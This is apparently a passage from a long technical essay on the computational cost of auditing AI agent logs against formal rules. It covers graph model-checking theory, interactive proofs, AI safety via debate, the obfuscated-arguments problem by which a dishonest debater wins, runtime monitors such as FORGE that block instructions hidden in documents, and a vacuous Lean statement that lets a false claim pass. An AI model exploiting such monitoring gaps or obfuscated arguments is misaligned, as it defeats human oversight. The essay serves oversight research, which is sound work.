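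The converse, that checking is easy whenever no such encoding exists, had been a conjecture since at least 2016. Eleftheriadis still described monadic dependence as the conjectured frontier in September 2026. In November 2026, Dreier, Mählmann and Toruńczyk proved the conjecture in *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Dependent Graph Classes*, giving an algorithm that takes O(n^(3+ε)) steps on every monadically dependent class, for any ε > 0. The constant factor depends on the class, the sentence and ε. Together with the 2024 result, this means that a hereditary class of graphs has fixed-parameter tractable first-order checking exactly when it is monadically dependent, assuming FPT ≠ AW[\*].

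A user of the algorithm doesn't need to know which class a graph comes from. The algorithm runs a series of versions with different settings in parallel, giving each half as much computing time as the one before, and returns the first answer. Every version gives the correct answer on every graph, so an auditor who is wrong about a log's structure may wait a long time but will still get the correct answer.

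### Building a graph in large steps

The proof uses a way of building graphs that Dreier and Toruńczyk (2025) introduced in *Merge-width and First-Order Model Checking*. A construction sequence starts with every point in its own part and every pair of points undecided. Each step either merges two parts or takes all the undecided pairs between two parts, or within one part, and makes them all links or all non-links. At the end, all points are in one part and every pair has been decided correctly.

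For the configuration file and the 500,000 entries that used it, the sequence can merge the entries into one part, then make all pairs between the file and this part links, and finally make all pairs within the part non-links. The radius-r width of a sequence is the largest number of parts that any point can reach, at any stage, along a path of at most r decided pairs. The width here is 2. If the sequence had decided the links one by one before merging the entries, the file would have reached more than 500,000 parts. The merge-width of a graph for a given radius is the smallest width that any sequence achieves.

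Twin-width, an older measure, also merges parts step by step. For each part, it counts how many other parts have some but not all of the possible links to it. Merge-width counts from single points instead, so it can stay small even when a large part has stray links to many others. Dreier, Mählmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width* that this lets merge-width describe sparse graphs as well.

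To check a sentence, a program follows the sequence and tracks each point's type, the list of formulas up to a certain depth that are true of its surroundings. After the last step, the types determine whether the sentence is true. Merging two parts hardly changes the types, but deciding pairs creates new short paths, so the program has to combine the types of points that were previously far apart. Dreier and Toruńczyk showed that checking a sentence this way is fixed-parameter tractable if the width stays below a constant and the input includes the sequence.

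Monadically dependent classes don't always have bounded merge-width. The companion paper on merge-width proves only that the width grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and gives an algorithm that finds a suitable sequence in slightly more than n³ steps. This bound on the width seemed too weak, because the number of possible types is a tower of exponentials in the width and so grows very fast even when the width grows slowly.

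Most of the possible types never occur. Suppose we pick 20 entries and describe every other entry by which of the 20 it is linked to. This gives 2²⁰ possible descriptions, or about a million. If we instead describe each entry by the set of descriptions among its neighbours, there are 2 to the power 2²⁰ possibilities, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Dreier, Mählmann and Toruńczyk proved that in a monadically dependent class, the number of types that actually occur is at most a fixed power of the number of chosen entries, at every fixed depth. Dreier, Mählmann and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Neighborhood Complexity and Radius-1 Merge-Width in Monadically Dependent Graph Classes* that the number of descriptions of the first kind that occur grows almost in proportion to the number of chosen entries.

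The proof of the general bound finds a set of entries somewhat larger than the set of chosen entries. For any given point, a few members of this larger set are enough to separate the point from the chosen entries, meaning that the point is far from all of them once links and non-links are swapped between certain groups of points. The point's type then depends only on how it relates to these few separators, and there are only polynomially many ways to choose them. The checking algorithm stores only the types that occur, so its running time depends on their number.

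The definitions, lemmas and theorems in the paper all have counterparts in the proof checker Lean. In a section on AI methodology, Dreier and colleagues report that they developed the approach without AI in summer 2025 and had a draft a year later, which they checked with help from GPT-6. The model found a gap in the proof of a lemma about how many labels are needed to describe the stages of a construction sequence, but couldn't repair it. They then asked a narrower question and learned from the answer that a different parameter in the companion paper would produce much shorter sequences with a slightly larger width. They saw immediately that this closed the gap. GPT-6 also suggested a shorter proof of another lemma.

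### What the theorem means for a million entries

On the log, n³ steps take 32 years, the same as three nested loops. With ε = 0.1 they take 126 years, before multiplying by the factor that depends on the sentence. The algorithm also stores a table of the distances between all pairs of points, which for the log has 10¹² cells and takes up a terabyte at one byte per cell.

The advantage over nested loops is that the exponent stays at about 3 however long the rule is. Whether this saves time in practice depends on the factor f, and the theorem gives no usable estimate of it. The usual definition of fixed-parameter tractability requires f to be computable, but this theorem does not guarantee that, so there may be no way to calculate from a rule's length how long the check could take. This is less of a concern for nowhere dense classes. Grohe and colleagues note that f is computable for all the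 natural ones, and that the exceptions are artificial.

Cubic time is also unnecessary for many sparse logs. If, for some fixed t, no log in a monadically dependent class has t entries each linked to the same t others, then the class is nowhere dense and the near-linear algorithm applies. The theorem's new cases are therefore all dense, so it matters more for theory than for an auditor whose rules only mention Used. But rules that mention the order of events make a log dense, because Before relates every two entries.

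### Time order and one cross-reference per entry

In some logs, each entry is linked to at most one other entry, which can be anywhere in the log. Without the order of events, such a log consists of separate pairs and single entries, and every first-order rule is easy to check. If rules can also refer to the next entry, each entry has at most three neighbours, so Seese's linear-time result applies. But if rules can use Before, checking becomes as hard as it is on all graphs.

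This follows from a classification in Bonnet, Giocanti and colleagues (2021), *Twin-width IV*, which covers hereditary classes of ordered graphs, meaning graphs whose points are arranged in a line. Every such class belongs to one of two types:

- Its twin-width is bounded, it contains at most cⁿ different graphs with n points for some constant c, and first-order checking is fixed-parameter tractable.
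- Its twin-width is unbounded, it contains at least ⌊n/2⌋! different graphs with n points, and first-order checking is AW[\*]-hard.

We can therefore classify the logs with at most one link per entry by counting them. Suppose the first half of a log records reading files and the second half records sending emails, each of which used a different one of those files. Theorists call this an ordered matching. The emails can use the files in any order, so there are (n/2)! such logs with n entries, or 2.4 · 10¹⁸ for n = 40. This number eventually exceeds cⁿ for every constant c, at about 540 entries for c = 10. Removing entries never gives the others more links, so the class of logs with at most one link per entry is hereditary, and checking specifications on it is AW[\*]-hard.

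We can confirm this with a direct construction. Let the log consist of sessions, each beginning with an entry that has a special label and no links. To encode a graph, write one session for each point, containing a separate entry for each of the point's edges. Then add a short session for every edge, with two further entries. One of them uses an entry from the session of the edge's first end, and the other uses an entry from the session of its second end. Each entry in a point's session serves only one edge, so no entry has more than one link. Now consider this rule:

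"There are k different sessions such that, for every two of them, some later session used data from both."

The translated sentence is true exactly when the graph has a k-clique. Other first-order sentences about the graph translate in the same way, with variables limited to the sessions that used nothing earlier. A log of a million entries can encode any graph with 600 points, and trying every group of ten points in such a graph would take about 50,000 years. Bonnet and colleagues prove the same hardness without the special label.

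The construction needs Before to determine which session an entry belongs to, because the session may have started any number of entries earlier. A formula that can refer only to the next entry is limited to going back a fixed number of entries.

The same counting test also identifies logs that are easy even with the order. If each entry can link only to the 100 entries immediately before it, it has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of links. There are then at most (2¹⁰⁰)ⁿ logs, which is cⁿ for a very large constant c. Logs whose links never cross are another example, as when an agent always finishes its most recent open subtask first. Each entry opens a subtask, closes the latest one or does neither, so there are at most 3ⁿ such logs.

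| Logs in which … | Rules with Used only | Rules with Used and Before |
|---|---|---|
| entries use only the previous 100 entries | easy | easy |
| every entry has at most one link, and links never cross | easy | easy |
| every entry has at most one link | easy | hard |
| every entry used at most one earlier entry | easy | hard |
| every entry used at most two earlier entries | hard | hard |

"Easy" here means that checking is fixed-parameter tractable for all first-order rules, and "hard" means that it is AW[\*]-hard. An agent that can look up anything in its own history, such as a file it read weeks ago, produces logs that are hard in this sense. Some rules, including all temporal rules without variables, still take little compute to check on these logs.

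A check can still be slow for the two classes listed as easy in the last column. Both include plain traces with labels and no links, so Frick and Grohe's non-elementary lower bound on f(k) applies to them.

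## Asking the producer of the object for evidence

Rewriting the rule and restricting the log both leave the whole check to the auditor. Instead, the agent that wrote the log, or another program with more computing power, could supply evidence with the log, and the auditor would check that evidence without searching. This works very well for rules that begin with "there is" but much less well for rules that begin with "for every".

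### Naming a witness

Suppose the rule is "eight entries all have links to one another". Listing cliques from the links takes up to 10²⁴ steps, or 32 million years, and fast matrix multiplication would still need a century or two. If the producer names the eight entries, the auditor only has to look up 28 pairs, which takes 28 nanoseconds. The witness is just eight 20-bit numbers. The auditor doesn't have to trust the producer or know how it found the group, because a false witness fails at least one lookup.

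Witnesses also help with some rules that start with "for every". If the rule is "every email belongs to a group of eight entries that all have links to one another", the producer can attach the numbers of the other seven entries to each email. With 100,000 emails, the auditor makes 2.8 million lookups in three milliseconds. But a rule about every two emails needs a witness for each of five billion pairs, and each further "for every" variable multiplies the number of witnesses again.

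### Why absence is harder to show

Many safety rules prohibit a pattern, so an agent that wants to pass the audit has to show that the pattern is absent. To show that no eight entries are all linked to one another, it has to rule out 2.5 · 10⁴³ groups. The obvious evidence, a list with one missing link for each group, would take far longer to read than the log would take to search.

Sometimes there is a short reason why a log doesn't contain such a group. If no entry used more than six others, the log can't contain the group, since the latest of the eight would have used the other seven. One pass over the links is enough to check this. However, a log can fail this test and still not contain the group. In the earlier example, where 1,000 entries each use all of another 1,000, there isn't even a triangle. That log has a different short reason, which is that its links only run between two sets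 of entries. But nobody knows a general method that finds a short reason for every log without the group. If the size of the group can grow with the log, most complexity theorists believe that some logs have no short reason.

### Checking a proof at one random point

Randomness can make some checks faster. In a Merlin–Arthur proof, Merlin, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power, sends a single message to Arthur, a checker with limited time, who tests it using random numbers. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) gives such proofs for the number of k-cliques in a graph. They can therefore show that a graph has no k-clique, by proving that the number is zero.

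For k = 8, the method splits each clique into two halves. For every group of four mutually linked entries, it counts the other such groups whose members are all linked to every entry in the first group. Each 8-clique adds 70 to the total, because there are 70 ways to choose the first half.

The counts all come from one formula, and the method turns them into the values of a single polynomial at different points. The producer sends the polynomial's coefficients. The auditor then picks a random number r, uses the formula to compute the correct value at r, and compares it with the value of the producer's polynomial at r. Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D numbers, so if the auditor chooses r from 1,000 · D possibilities, a false proof passes with probability at most one in 1,000. The auditor must keep r secret until the proof arrives, because a producer who knew r could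 send a wrong polynomial that has the correct value there. If the values match, the auditor can evaluate the polynomial to get all the counts.

Williams's theorem gives a checking time of n^(⌊k/2⌋ + 2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For an 8-clique this is n⁶, compared with n⁸ for nested loops. The proof is about n⁵ bits long. Jin, Akmal and colleagues later reduced the checking time to n^⌈k/2⌉, which is n⁴ for an 8-clique.

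Björklund and Kaski (2016), in *How proofs are prepared at Camelot*, used fast matrix multiplication for values of k divisible by 6. The size of their proof and the time to check it are both about n^(ωk/6), the square root of the n^(ωk/3) steps that direct search takes. With ω = 9/4 and k = 6, the proof size and checking time are about n^2.25.

These bounds depend on the number of entries, while the best direct methods for the log depend on the number of links. The table therefore includes a second log, in which all million links are among 1,414 entries and the auditor can ignore the other entries.

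| Pattern to rule out | Method | Steps | Running log | Links among 1,414 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-clique | listing from links | m⁴ | 32 million years | 32 million years |
| 8-clique | Williams's proof | n⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁹ years | 250 years |
| 8-clique | Jin and colleagues' proof | n⁴ | 32 million years | 1 hour |
| 6-clique | matrix multiplication from links | m^2.25 | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 6-clique | Björklund and Kaski's proof | n^2.25 | 9 hours | 12 milliseconds |

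So these proofs save nothing on the running log, which has few links, but save a great deal on the second log. The times again omit constant and logarithmic factors.

Someone also has to prepare the proof. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) shows that the prover in Williams's clique proof can do this in about nᵏ steps, which for an 8-clique would take 500 million years even on the second log. The total work for Björklund and Kaski's proof grows no faster with n than that of the best direct search. For 6-cliques on the second log, it takes about 42 hours, and many machines can share the work by each computing the polynomial at a few points. If they compute twice as many values as necessary, the auditor can recover the correct proof even when almost a quarter of the values are wrong, and can identify the machines that sent the wrong ones.

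Evidence of this kind also works for a rule from an earlier section, "there are two confidential files that no email used together". With 20,000 files and 100 emails, comparing all pairs takes 20 seconds. Checking Williams's proof of the number of such pairs takes about two million steps, or two milliseconds before logarithmic factors. Preparing the proof with the method in *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* takes up to an hour, much longer than comparing all pairs. Using the proof therefore makes sense only if the auditor's time is far more valuable than the producer's.

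### Asking the producer questions

If the auditor can question the producer, checking any first-order rule can take time close to linear in the size of the log. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first presented in 2008) gives an interactive proof for any problem that a family of shallow, regularly built circuits can solve. Every fixed first-order sentence has such circuits, because the nested loops that check it become layers of "and" and "or" gates.

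The producer first claims that the circuit's output is, say, "no such group". The protocol then goes down through the circuit, one layer at a time. It writes the claim about each layer as a sum over several variables and checks it as follows:

1. The producer sends a short polynomial in which the first variable is still open.
2. The auditor checks that the polynomial's values add up to the claimed sum.
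3. The auditor replaces the variable with a random number, which leaves a claim with one variable fewer.

Once every variable has a number, the remaining claim is about the layer below. At the bottom layer, the claim is about the value of a polynomial that encodes the log, and the auditor can compute that value in about one pass over the log.

The number of steps the checker takes is n times a power of log n, and the length of the messages is only a power of log n. If the power in the checker's step count were 3, the auditor would need eight seconds to check a rule with three variables on the log. A false claim survives one run with a probability of at most 1/2, so 20 runs reduce the risk to at most one in a million. This holds however much computing power a dishonest producer has.

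The exponent k remains in the producer's running time, because the producer has to evaluate the circuit. That running time is polynomial in the circuit's size, and the circuit for nested loops has about nᵏ gates, so preparing the proof takes at least about as long as running the loops. The producer can use a smaller circuit if one exists, and *Counting t-cliques* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2018) gives a simpler protocol for cliques. But an honest proof that the log doesn't contain the pattern is possible only if someone can find out whether it does.

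### A game between two players

Another arrangement uses two producers with opposite interests. Any first-order sentence defines a game between a defender, who wants to show that it is true, and a challenger, who wants to show that it is false. Take the earlier rule that one confidential file reached every email through exactly one entry in between:

∃x ( Secret(x) ∧ ∀y ( Email(y) → ∃z ( Used(y, z) ∧ Used(z, x) ) ) )

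The defender chooses a file x, say entry 97. The challenger looks for an email that this file did not reach and chooses y = 812,004. The defender answers with z = 40,551, an entry meant to connect the two. The judge then looks up whether 97 is confidential, whether 812,004 is an email, and whether the two links exist. In general, the defender chooses the value for each "there is" and the challenger chooses the value for each "for every", so a sentence with k variables takes k moves and a few lookups.

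The sentence is true exactly when the defender can win against every possible challenger. If the defender wins one game, either the sentence is true or the challenger missed a better move.

This is the structure of AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides who is right. The 2018 paper proves that if the debaters play perfectly and the judge works in polynomial time, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, including checking first-order sentences of any length.

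*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In one of its protocols, the first debater writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the second points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the position of that gate and checks only that gate, reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. The obvious circuit for checking whether the log contains an 8-clique has about 10⁴⁵ gates, so the judge would read about 150 bits. The paper also proves that the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem that debate can decide efficiently.

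### When the honest side can't find the flaw

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose the defender claims that no eight entries all have links to one another. For any eight entries the challenger names, the defender only has to point to a missing link. If the claim is false, the challenger has to find eight entries that are all linked to one another, which may take millions of years. If the challenger fails to find them, the judge sees the defender win even though the claim is false.

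Both debaters can know that an argument is wrong without either being able to say where. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Her example is a debater who falsely claims that a large number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but the opponent has to choose the range that contains a factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for a product of two sufficiently large primes.

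*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the PSPACE theorem that humans could supervise systems that solve problems in PSPACE, but argues that research on oversight should focus on learning instead. The objection seems right to me on complexity grounds alone, because the theorem limits the judge's work but not the debaters'.

 

### Estimating where a flaw might be

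*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into q subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and predict whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgment replaces the estimate.

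Suppose one of ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which. The estimator assigns a 90% probability to each subclaim that a range contains no factor. Whichever range the prover picks, that estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains little. The paper proves that, on average over many questions, an estimator can withstand any dishonest prover with only moderately more computation. The computation required includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few parts at a time. An early preprint had an error in the main theorem, which the current version corrects.

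In this protocol, an estimator who is allowed to be slightly unsure about every subclaim can defeat a correct argument that needs all of them to be true. Honest provers can therefore count on winning only with stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol and measured stability exactly. The prover answers each subclaim. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing them all would change the conclusion. The opponent weights the subclaims so that every sensitive block has total weight at least 1 and the sum of all the weights, ρ, is as small as possible. The opponent then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's conclusion is wrong, the wrong answers form a sensitive block, so the opponent picks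 one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

Their example is a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. If two thirds of the papers support it, ρ is 4, however many papers there are. With 99 papers at each of three levels, a random challenge reaches a flaw with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake would overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50.

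The same measure, ρ, shows why claims of presence and absence differ so much. Suppose a prover repeatedly divides the groups of eight entries into ten parts. If the claim is that a clique exists, the prover marks one part as containing it, and only reversing that answer changes the conclusion. So ρ is 1, and the debate gives the witness one digit at a time. If the claim is that no clique exists, all ten answers must be correct, so ρ is 10. Reaching single groups takes 44 levels, so a random challenge would find a lone clique with a probability of about one in 10⁴⁴.

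Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better than ρᵈ queries for d levels if the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it. This limit does not apply to a formal rule about a log, because the links are data that an auditor can encode as a polynomial. The interactive proof above uses this encoding to certify absence with little checking. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends such single-prover proofs to computations that consult human judgment, but only if the computation tolerates some wrong judgments or the judgments have a suitable algebraic structure.

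Experiments with language models instead test whether judges benefit from hearing arguments in ordinary language. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters. In one setting of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A judge who only looks up links can't be persuaded of a false one, so these results matter mainly for claims that nobody has formalised.

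### Proofs that a machine can check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, for mathematical subclaims and keeping prover-estimator debate for less precise ones. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, but Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. Lecture notes from MIT point out that the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, and can even be done by a language model, as long as the kernel accepts the result.

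For the log example, a Lean proof could establish for every log that if no entry used more than six others, no eight entries are all linked to one another. An ordinary program then only has to test the condition on each new log. Formal proofs can also be long and difficult, like the Lean version of the theorem on monadically dependent graph classes in the previous section. But if a log has no eight such entries and there is no simple reason why, a formal proof may have to go through the search case by case, and the kernel would have to check every case.

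A person still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. Lean's reference manual recommends the tool Comparator for proofs from sources that may be malicious. The user writes the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file and lists the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it in the kernel and checks that it proves the same theorem. The user can also add a second, separately written kernel. A newer version of the manual includes "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases these precautions are meant for.

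None of this detects a mistake in the trusted file. Suppose the file contains the statement "there are no x₁, …, x₈ such that xᵢ and xⱼ have a link for all i and j", but the author meant all *different* i and j. No entry has a link to itself, so the statement as written is true of every log, including one with thousands of 8-cliques. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and Comparator would confirm that it matches the file. To notice the error, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. They also have to check where the log's data came from to be sure that the proof is about the right log.

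## Checking a long AI output against a short rule

An auditor usually starts with a rule in English and has to choose a formal version of it before using any of the methods above. Suppose a company has four rules for the agent that wrote the million-entry log:

1. After reading a confidential file, the agent sends no email until a human gives approval.
2. No email to an outside address contains data from a customer file.
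3. No six entries are all linked to one another.
4. The agent sends no harmful emails.

The longest has 15 words. Suppose again that one entry in ten records sending an email, which makes 100,000 emails.

### From four English rules to four running times

In first-order logic, the approval rule is

∀x ∀y ( ( Secret(x) ∧ Email(y) ∧ Before(x, y) ) → ∃z ( Approval(z) ∧ Before(x, z) ∧ Before(z, y) ) )

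Three variables mean three nested loops and 32 years. The three Before relations connect every two of the variables, so they form a triangle. But the rule is only about order, so temporal logic can express it, with S for "since":

G( email → ¬( ¬approval S secret ) )

The formula means that after reading a confidential file, the agent sends no email until an approval has followed. It has eight subformulas, so the table algorithm takes eight milliseconds. The formula assumes that one approval covers everything the agent has read so far, which the English rule doesn't specify. If each file needs its own approval, the program also needs a list of files, as in the earlier rule about deletions, but it still makes only one pass.

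A violation of the second rule is a pattern with two variables:

∃x ∃y ( Outside(x) ∧ Used(x, y) ∧ Customer(y) )

The pattern is acyclic, and one pass over the links finds every match in a few milliseconds. However, the pattern misses an agent that summarises a customer file and then emails the summary. To catch such cases, the rule has to follow chains of any length, which also takes milliseconds, as with the confidential files in the section on data complexity. This version will raise some false alarms, since an email can depend on a summary without containing any customer data.

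The third rule forbids a 6-clique, a pattern with six variables and 15 atoms. The acyclicity test can't remove any of the atoms, and no equivalent conjunctive query has fewer than six variables. Listing cliques from the links takes up to 32 years. Using matrix multiplication takes nine hours, ignoring constant factors.

Before starting either search, a program should check whether the data makes the long one unnecessary. Each member of a 6-clique has links to five others, so the program can delete every entry with fewer than five links, then repeat this because each deletion removes links from other entries. This takes milliseconds and never breaks up a 6-clique. At most 400,000 entries can remain, since each needs at least five links and a million links have only two million ends. If none remain, the log satisfies the rule. If some remain but no entry used more than 20 others, the program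 can test every group of five among the entries that each one used, which takes at most eight seconds. The long search is necessary only if some entries used many others. A witness would prove a violation with 15 lookups, but the agent has no such witness to prove that the log contains no 6-clique.

The fourth rule looks like the easiest:

∀x ( Email(x) → ¬Harmful(x) )

The rule has one variable and no cycle, and a program could check it in a millisecond if the harmful emails in the log were labelled. They aren't, so a person or a language model has to read all the emails. At one second per email, a model would take 28 hours, or less if many copies worked in parallel.

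| Rule | Variables | Cycle | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval after a confidential file | 3 | yes | rewrite in temporal logic | 8 milliseconds |
| Customer data in outside emails | 2 | no | check directly | a few milliseconds |
| Six linked entries | 6 | yes | delete entries, then search | milliseconds to 9 hours or more |
| Harmful emails | 1 | no | have a model judge each email | 28 hours |

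### Words that nobody has defined

The work of supplying a missing label depends on how many entries someone has to read together. An email with half of the instructions for making a poison may be harmful only alongside a second email with the other half. Harmful must then take two emails as arguments, so the rule has a second variable that its wording doesn't show.

*Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of having a language model compare every row of one table with every row of another. For r₁ and r₂ rows, it is

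r₁ · r₂ · ( p + s₁ + s₂ + g )

where p is the length of the fixed instructions, s₁ and s₂ are the average lengths of the rows, and g is the cost of the one-word answer, all measured in tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). Suppose an email has 200 tokens, the instructions and answer cost as much as another 100, and a million tokens cost one dollar. Judging each email alone then takes 30 million tokens, or $30. Judging all five billion pairs takes 2.5 trillion tokens, or $2.5 million.

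The same paper describes a cheaper method that puts a block of rows from each side into one prompt. With 50 emails per block, the cost falls to about $40,000, but the model has to compare 2,500 pairs in each call, and the number of calls still grows with the square of the number of emails. *Featurized-Decomposition Join* (2025) reduces the number of calls by first comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and gives statistical guarantees for the approximate result. *Uber-Join* (2026) includes methods in which the model reads a few sample rows and writes a program to do the comparison, so the number of model calls doesn't depend on the size of the tables. This could work for "two emails quote different prices for the same product", but probably not for "two emails are harmful together".

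Labels from a model also contain mistakes. If the model wrongly labels 1% of harmless emails as harmful, a log of 100,000 harmless emails produces 1,000 false alarms. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) therefore gives each basic fact a probability and turns the rules that combine the facts into equations, so that the uncertainty carries over to the conclusion.

It also helps to apply the undefined word last. To check "no harmful email uses a confidential file", a program can first find the emails that use one. If 500 do, judging which are harmful takes 500 model calls instead of 100,000.

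The alternative is to replace the word with something a program can test, but this can change the rule. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wanted to know whether agents' answers about computer code were based on what the agents had looked up. Their formal rule required every file name, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some earlier tool output. Of 1,917 runs, 20.9% passed this test, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the record supported every factual claim in only 6.4%. Refusals to answer pass the formal test automatically because they contain nothing for it to check.

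### What generated code will do

Some entries in the log may contain programs. The rule "No script contains a delete command" concerns only the text of the scripts, so one pass searching for the command is enough to check it. The rule "No script will delete customer data" also has one variable, but it depends on what a script does when it runs, and no algorithm can decide for every script whether it will delete the data. To see why, take any program P that does not itself delete customer data, and consider a script that runs P and then deletes the data. The script deletes the data exactly when P halts, so an algorithm for this rule would solve the halting problem.

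The text of a script is a poor guide to whether it deletes data, because a delete command may be in a branch that never runs, and the script can delete data by calling another program. An auditor can run the script on a copy of the data and check the log, but this shows only what happened in that run. Other settings or inputs may lead to a different result.

If the agent is still working, the company can intercept each deletion as the script attempts it, instead of predicting the script's behaviour. It then checks whether that deletion is allowed after the events so far, using a rule about a finite trace. Several groups have designed languages for such rules.

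### Rule languages for AI agents

*AgentSpec* (2025) was one of the first, and its rules mainly concern the action the agent is about to take. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added rules about the sequence of actions. Its system, Agent-C, has operators such as "before", "after", "for all" and "exists", and its rules can depend on the current state of the database behind a tool. One rule allows a customer-service agent to open an order only after it has identified the customer and only if the order belongs to that customer. If the model proposes a forbidden call, Agent-C makes it generate another.

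Elkoussy and Perez's language, AgentLTL, combines temporal logic with variables for values in the trace, such as file names, and also accepts tests that users write. The program evaluates "for every file" by substituting each file into the formula in turn, so nesting three such quantifiers over 1,000 files gives a billion copies of the formula. This doesn't matter in their benchmark, where the correct traces have at most 50 calls.

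In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) chose Datalog because its rules can follow chains of any length. Their system, FORGE, records which events each new event may depend on, and blocks an outgoing message if it depends, even indirectly, on both a secret file and an untrusted document. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rules on where data may be stored. Containers can be nested, so these rules must also follow chains of any length, which first-order temporal logic can't express in general.

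| System | Test | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec* | Open-weight models in customer service | 37.8% of behaviour compliant | 82.3% |
| Agent-C | The same models | 37.8% compliant | 100% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% compliant | 100% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5 | 83.7% compliant | 100% |
| FORGE | Attacks through instructions hidden in documents | 14.1% succeed | 0.9% succeed |
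| AgentLTL | Gemma-4-31B on artificial procedures | score of 0.79 | 0.96 |
| AgentLTL | Qwen3-Next-80B on the same procedures | score of 0.87 | 0.83 |

Agent-C scores 100% by design because it lets through only calls that satisfy the formal rules, but this doesn't show that the rules match what the company meant. AgentLTL scores lower because this version warns the agent about a bad call but carries it out if the agent repeats it. Rules such as "every file the agent opens is eventually closed" also can't be fully checked until the end of the run. The warnings helped five of seven models.

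Blocking can also stop useful work. In the test with hidden instructions, agents completed 83.7% of harmless tasks without FORGE and 62.5% with it.

The checks themselves take little time. FORGE's median decision takes less than a millisecond, and the median customer-service task took at most 7% longer. In another experiment, run times rose by 35% to 104%, partly because agents took extra steps after FORGE blocked something. *VIGIL* (2026), which translates written instructions for agents into logic, adds 4.38 seconds per trace, 92.5% of which is a single call to a language model for the translation.

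Palumbo and colleagues give Datalog's polynomial data complexity as one reason for its efficiency. But the rule against six linked entries also has polynomial data complexity, and it can take years to check. FORGE is fast because its example rules only pass marks along links and because the test runs are short. FORGE also records each message from the model as depending on everything in its context. If each of a million messages had 1,000 earlier ones in its context, there would be a billion links. A pass over them would still take only a second, but the six-entry rule would no longer be useful, because any six messages in a row would form a clique and break it.

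A rule can also be useless because the log lacks the events it mentions. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed existing records of agent runs through a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. They wrote five general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval", covering actions such as deletions and payments. The monitor flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In banking tasks the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%. The records contain no approvals, so every risky action broke a rule. They acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. More specific rules, such as those about where a payee's account number came from, were better at separating attacks from normal work.

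Other limits come from the choice of logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that "an alarm goes off within k steps" can be expressed in ordinary past-time temporal logic. The logic can't express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window, because it can't do arithmetic. None of these languages can judge the meaning of free text unless someone adds a predicate for it. In *RvLLM* (2025), experts write such predicates, each with a description in ordinary language.

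### Why a language model compares pairs

An auditor could also give the log and the English rule to a language model. Most current models are transformers, whose main operation is called attention. For each token i, an attention unit computes three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares every query with every key and computes a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

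The weight wᵢⱼ is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j. A model has many such units, which theorists call heads, arranged in layers. Between the layers, it processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only through these pairwise comparisons.

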